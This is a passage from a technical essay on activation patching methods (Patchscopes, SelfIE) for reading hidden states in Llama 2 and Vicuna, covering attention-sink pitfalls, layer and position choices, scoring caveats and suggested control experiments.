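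The comparison is also not entirely fair to the tuned lens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted it by least squares to the last hidden state, instead of training it on the model's output probabilities as Belrose and colleagues did. They seem to have used one pair of states per text. For the 13B model, each output coordinate then has 5,121 numbers to fit from 10,000 examples. Under the usual assumptions for ordinary least squares, the expected squared error on new text is about

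$$\frac{n}{n-p} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000-5{,}121} \approx 2.05$$

times the error of the best possible linear fit. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on far more data. A better tuned lens might narrow the gap above layer 10, and it might also extend its small lead in the first ten layers.

The prompt itself seems to help. In Llama 2 13B, five random sets of demonstrations gave similar results, especially in the upper layers. A prompt of padding tokens followed by a single ordinary token did worse overall, even though it kept the state at its original position.

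### Describing a name

For the early layers, Ghandeharioun and colleagues designed a different prompt. It lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends in the placeholder "x". The researchers replaced the state at "x" with one from the last token of another name, and the model generated a description. This tests what information about the name the state contains at that layer. The logit lens, applied to the same state, would show predictions for the token after the name, perhaps "was" or a comma.

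For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B produced the following:

| Layer | Description generated from the state at "Wales" |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title held by queens |
| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates, marriage and reputation |

The state at "Wales" seems to incorporate the words of the name from right to left. Other names show the same pattern. In Pythia 12B, the state for "Alexander the Great" produced text about Great Britain, then about the Wall Street Crash of 1929, and only at layer 5 about the ancient ruler. In Vicuna, the state for "Will Smith" first produced text about the Smithsonian museums.

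Some of each answer comes from the prompt. "Country in the United Kingdom" copies the wording of the Syria entry, "Country in the Middle East", and only the words "the United Kingdom" clearly depend on the patched state. Still, after one or two layers the state already contains readable information about the current word.

The researchers repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular names from a question-answering dataset. They compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts have in common. In both Vicuna models, the scores rose for the first five layers and then slowly fell. Scores were much lower for the least popular names.

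Despite the fall, the model may still encode who Diana is after layer 5. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna correctly described a socialite at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 it wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". It was describing the "x", which later tokens could still attend to in the earlier layers. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) reran the experiment with every state patched into the first layer, and reported that a 40-layer model typically resolves a name before layer 20.

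The name Vicuna covers models based on both Llama 1 and Llama 2. FastChat, the project that distributes them, lists versions up to 1.3 as based on Llama 1 and version 1.5 as based on Llama 2. The appendix of *Patchscopes* describes Vicuna as a Llama 1 model, which is consistent with the slides, where one demonstration is labeled version 1.1.

The Diana result is most likely evidence about Llama 2's predecessor, the original LLaMA. One piece of evidence against this is a third-party copy of the code instructions from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, which adds the weight differences of StableVicuna, a related model, to Llama 2 13B. This is probably a slip in the instructions, because CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B* page gives the original LLaMA 13B as the model to add them to.

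### Which state to take

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Diana" can't reflect the words "Princess of Wales" that follow. Of the tokens in a name, only the last can carry information from the whole name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the hidden state at that token, following earlier research that found that models build their representation of a subject there.

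Llama 2 may need further precautions because of its attention sinks. I found no published Patchscope test of the BOS token or other sink positions, so I inferred these precautions from how sinks work.

BOS should stay in front of the source text. The source prompt is often just a name, and if that name is a single token, its last token is also the first token of the text. Without BOS, that token becomes the attention sink, and the later layers get almost the same input whatever the word was. Moving the state to another prompt doesn't fix this, so the model would probably write much the same description for "Spain" as for "Titanic".

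In the 7B model, the first full stop or newline is also a sink, which can be a problem when reading the state at the last token. If the tokenizer makes the full stop in "Martin Luther King Jr." a separate token, the name's last token is the first full stop in the prompt. One can avoid this by reading the state at "Jr" instead, or by putting a short sentence with a full stop before the name, since only the first full stop has massive activations. The 13B model doesn't need this precaution.

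If the only state available to patch is a sink state, the mapping f could set that state's two massive coordinates to zero before patching. It is an open question whether the other coordinates hold anything the model can describe.

### Where to put it

In Llama 2 without BOS, beginning the target prompt with the placeholder, as in "x is a country in", is a bad choice at any layer. If the researcher patches after the sink has formed, the patch overwrites the massive activations with an ordinary state. This resembles the experiment in which Sun and colleagues set those activations to zero and ruined the model's predictions. The text generated after the patch could be nonsense even if the patched state was readable.

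Patching before the sink forms may not help. The first position might develop massive activations as usual, which would overwhelm the patched content in every later layer. Or the unfamiliar vector might fail to trigger them, leaving the model without its sink. Putting BOS before the placeholder avoids both problems, because the placeholder is no longer the first token.

In the 7B model, the placeholder shouldn't be the prompt's first full stop or newline either. Overwriting that token would remove only the second sink, so it would probably do less damage.

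The leftover "x" is a separate problem, which the Paris Hilton example shows. If the replacement takes place after layer 7, the model has already computed the placeholder's keys and values for layers 1 to 7 from "x". Every later token can attend to these in the first seven layers, and to keys and values computed from the Paris Hilton hidden state from layer 8 onward.

When the placeholder "x" is the last token of the prompt, it doesn't affect the first generated token, because the model computes that token at the patched position itself, but it does affect the next one. A placeholder in the middle of the prompt affects even the first generated token, through the words between the placeholder and the end of the prompt. Hussein and colleagues therefore recommend late target positions. Early target layers also help, because "x" is then visible in fewer layers.

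| Rule for Llama 2 | Basis |
|---|---|
| Read the last token of a name | backward-looking attention and earlier research |
| Keep BOS in front of both prompts | inferred from sinks |
| Don't read the first token or, in 7B, the first full stop or newline | inferred from sinks |
| Don't patch over the first token | inferred from sinks |
| Put the placeholder late in the target prompt | rule of thumb from experiments |
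| Patch into early or middle layers | tested in GPT-J and Vicuna |

### Different layers and different lengths

The best evidence for the last rule in the table comes from tests that varied both the source and the target layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took a hidden state from a country's name, patched it in place of the "x" in phrases such as "The largest city in x", and had GPT-J complete them. This worked best when both layers were in the first half of the network. Late source layers gave worse results, probably because the state had shifted towards the next token. Late target layers also gave worse results, because the "x" had already affected the layers before the patch.

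In a Vicuna test with two-step questions, they patched the state for "the company that created Visual Basic Script" into an earlier position of the same question, which asked for the company's CEO. Target layers from about 6 to 16 worked best. Hussein and colleagues suggest starting with matching source and target layers, and moving the target earlier to get a longer description.

Hidden states tend to have larger norms at deeper layers, and a block's output changes the direction of a large-norm state less than that of a small-norm one. Moving a state between layers can therefore affect how much the following blocks change its direction, and none of these experiments isolate that effect.

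A state patched from a late layer into an early one may therefore pass through many blocks almost unchanged, while a short state patched from an early layer into a late one may quickly lose its content. The mapping f could correct this by rescaling the state to the usual length at the target layer. Rescaling wouldn't help with a sink state, because it would shrink the informative coordinates along with the massive ones.

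Patching can work despite this mismatch, since Kaplan and colleagues also moved states between layers in their repetition test and still recovered most of the words. Position is less of a concern in Llama 2 than in GPT-2, because Llama 2 doesn't add a position vector to the state.

### Summaries from Llama 2 70B

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced a similar method at about the same time and tested it on the chat version of Llama 2 70B. Its prompt presents the hidden state as a user's message and begins the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The method repeats the placeholder five times and replaces all five copies at layer 3 with the same state, whichever layer it came from.

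This set-up follows most of the rules above. The placeholders come after the marker that opens the user's turn, so the first position keeps its own state. Because the target layer is early, the original placeholders are visible in only three layers. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler example with the placeholder at the start of the prompt, which would be risky in Llama 2 without BOS.

The method was tested on short descriptions of a text-based game world, in which an object might be open or closed. The hidden state at the last mention of the object was patched into a prompt that told the model to choose between the correct condition and a wrong one. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the source layer, with later layers doing better. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well.

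Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 60–80% of the information, but guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so 60% is a weak result and 80% a moderately good one. The results still show that Llama 2 70B's hidden states influence the answers in the right direction, without any training.

The same paper has a useful way to tell which words in a description depend on the state. A model that starts with "Mount Everest" may add "is a popular tourist attraction" simply because that is a likely continuation. For each generated word $t_i$, the relevancy score compares its probability with and without the patched state h, while keeping the prompt I and the words written so far:

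$$\text{score}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

The word "tourist" scores near zero if, after the model has written "Mount Everest is a popular", it is just as likely without the patched state as with it. "Everest" should score high.

### What the second run can add

The main objection to all these methods is that the second run may supply information that the state lacks. At layer 6, Vicuna's description of Diana included her dates, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work. The state only needed to identify her, because the 34 layers that ran after the patch could have retrieved the rest, just as they would if someone had typed her name.

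Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that patching doesn't guarantee that the state itself stores everything in the output. But they argue that the new prompt blocks any further information from the source text, so the method shows what the later computation can decode from the state alone.

This is a good answer for some claims. The target prompt never mentions Diana, so something in the state must have led the model to her, and the sudden change between layers 5 and 6 supports this. The defence fails for the claim that the state at layer 6 contains her year of birth. "1961" could score high even if the state only identifies Diana and later layers look up the year, so the relevancy score doesn't help much here.

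A larger target model makes it harder to tell whether a description comes from the patched hidden state or from the target model itself. Patching from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, using a learned matrix and constant to convert the hidden states, generally gave better descriptions, but the 13B model may also store more information about the people described.

Generous scoring can also make the results look stronger. In GPT-J, patching found a company's CEO 47.8% of the time, and a trained probe 5.0%. But patching counted as correct if the name appeared in the first 20 tokens of the output for any target layer, while the probe had one attempt. On the two-step questions, patching got 50% of 46 questions right and the unmodified model 19.57%. Here patching could succeed with any combination of source and target layer, which allows up to 1,600 attempts per question with 40 layers. The paper fairly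 presents this as a proof of concept.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested the objection on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They first gave the model only the source text and the question, without hidden states. On six sets of factual questions, Llama answered 64% correctly. Patching reached 38%, even though it counted as correct if any of 32 target layers produced the right answer. With a single source layer and a single target layer, it averaged roughly 10%. LIT, a method that trains a model to answer questions about all the states in a layer, also reached 64%.

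These questions therefore can't show that patching reveals anything beyond the input text. Li and colleagues regard that as a serious weakness, because researchers already have the text. The weakness matters less for Llama 2's early layers. If the logit lens output is flat at layer 5 and a Patchscope recovers the word "Spain" from the same state, the state clearly contains information, even though "Spain" was in the prompt.

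Li and colleagues then tried to separate the knowledge that came from each run. They trained a copy of Llama on biographies of invented people and patched its hidden states into a model that had not been trained on those biographies. The figures below are averages over six attributes, such as a person's country and favourite food.

| Biographies | Text alone, untrained model | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
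| Attributes typical for the name | 15% | 23% |
| Same attributes, shuffled between people | 1% | 12% |
| Made-up attributes | 0% | 0% |

The untrained model could guess some of the attributes when they fitted the names. When the attributes were made up, patching never produced the right answer, although the first model had learned them. The 12% in the middle row comes mostly from favourite sports and games, which have so few possible answers that at least one of 32 attempts is likely to be right by chance.

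The zero may be because the second model can't put unfamiliar facts into words, or because the facts weren't in the states yet, since the average covers source layers 1 to 15. Either way, the result undermines the assumption that a correct answer normally comes from the state, because patching didn't produce the answer when the second run couldn't supply it.

In the reverse test, the second model knew the invented people and the first did not. Patching still gave the right attributes 24% to 50% of the time, when a faithful reading should have found nothing. This evidence against patching is weaker than it appears, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers. If 32 layers each guessed independently among ten answers, at least one would be right 97% of the time. LIT gave only one answer per question and still reached 45% on favourite food, which is better evidence that the second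 model was using its own knowledge.

### Controls for Llama 2

In a Patchscope on Llama 2 alone, both runs have the same knowledge, so Li's separation isn't available without extra training, but three simpler controls are. We can run the target prompt with the placeholder left in place to see what the prompt produces by itself, patch in a random vector of the same length to see what the model writes when the state has no meaningful content, and patch in a state from an unrelated text at the same layer to see how much of the output any real state would produce. If Vicuna had described random vectors as countries, we could infer very little from "Country in Europe" at layer 3.

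Sources that differ in only one respect are even more informative. "Diana, Princess of Wales" and "Catherine, Princess of Wales" differ only in the first name. If the model described Diana for both at layer 6, it would be defaulting to the most famous holder of the title. If it described the right woman each time, the state at "Wales" must already reflect the first name. "New South Wales" could test the earliest layers, where a description of a country in the United Kingdom would show that the state still represents only the last word.
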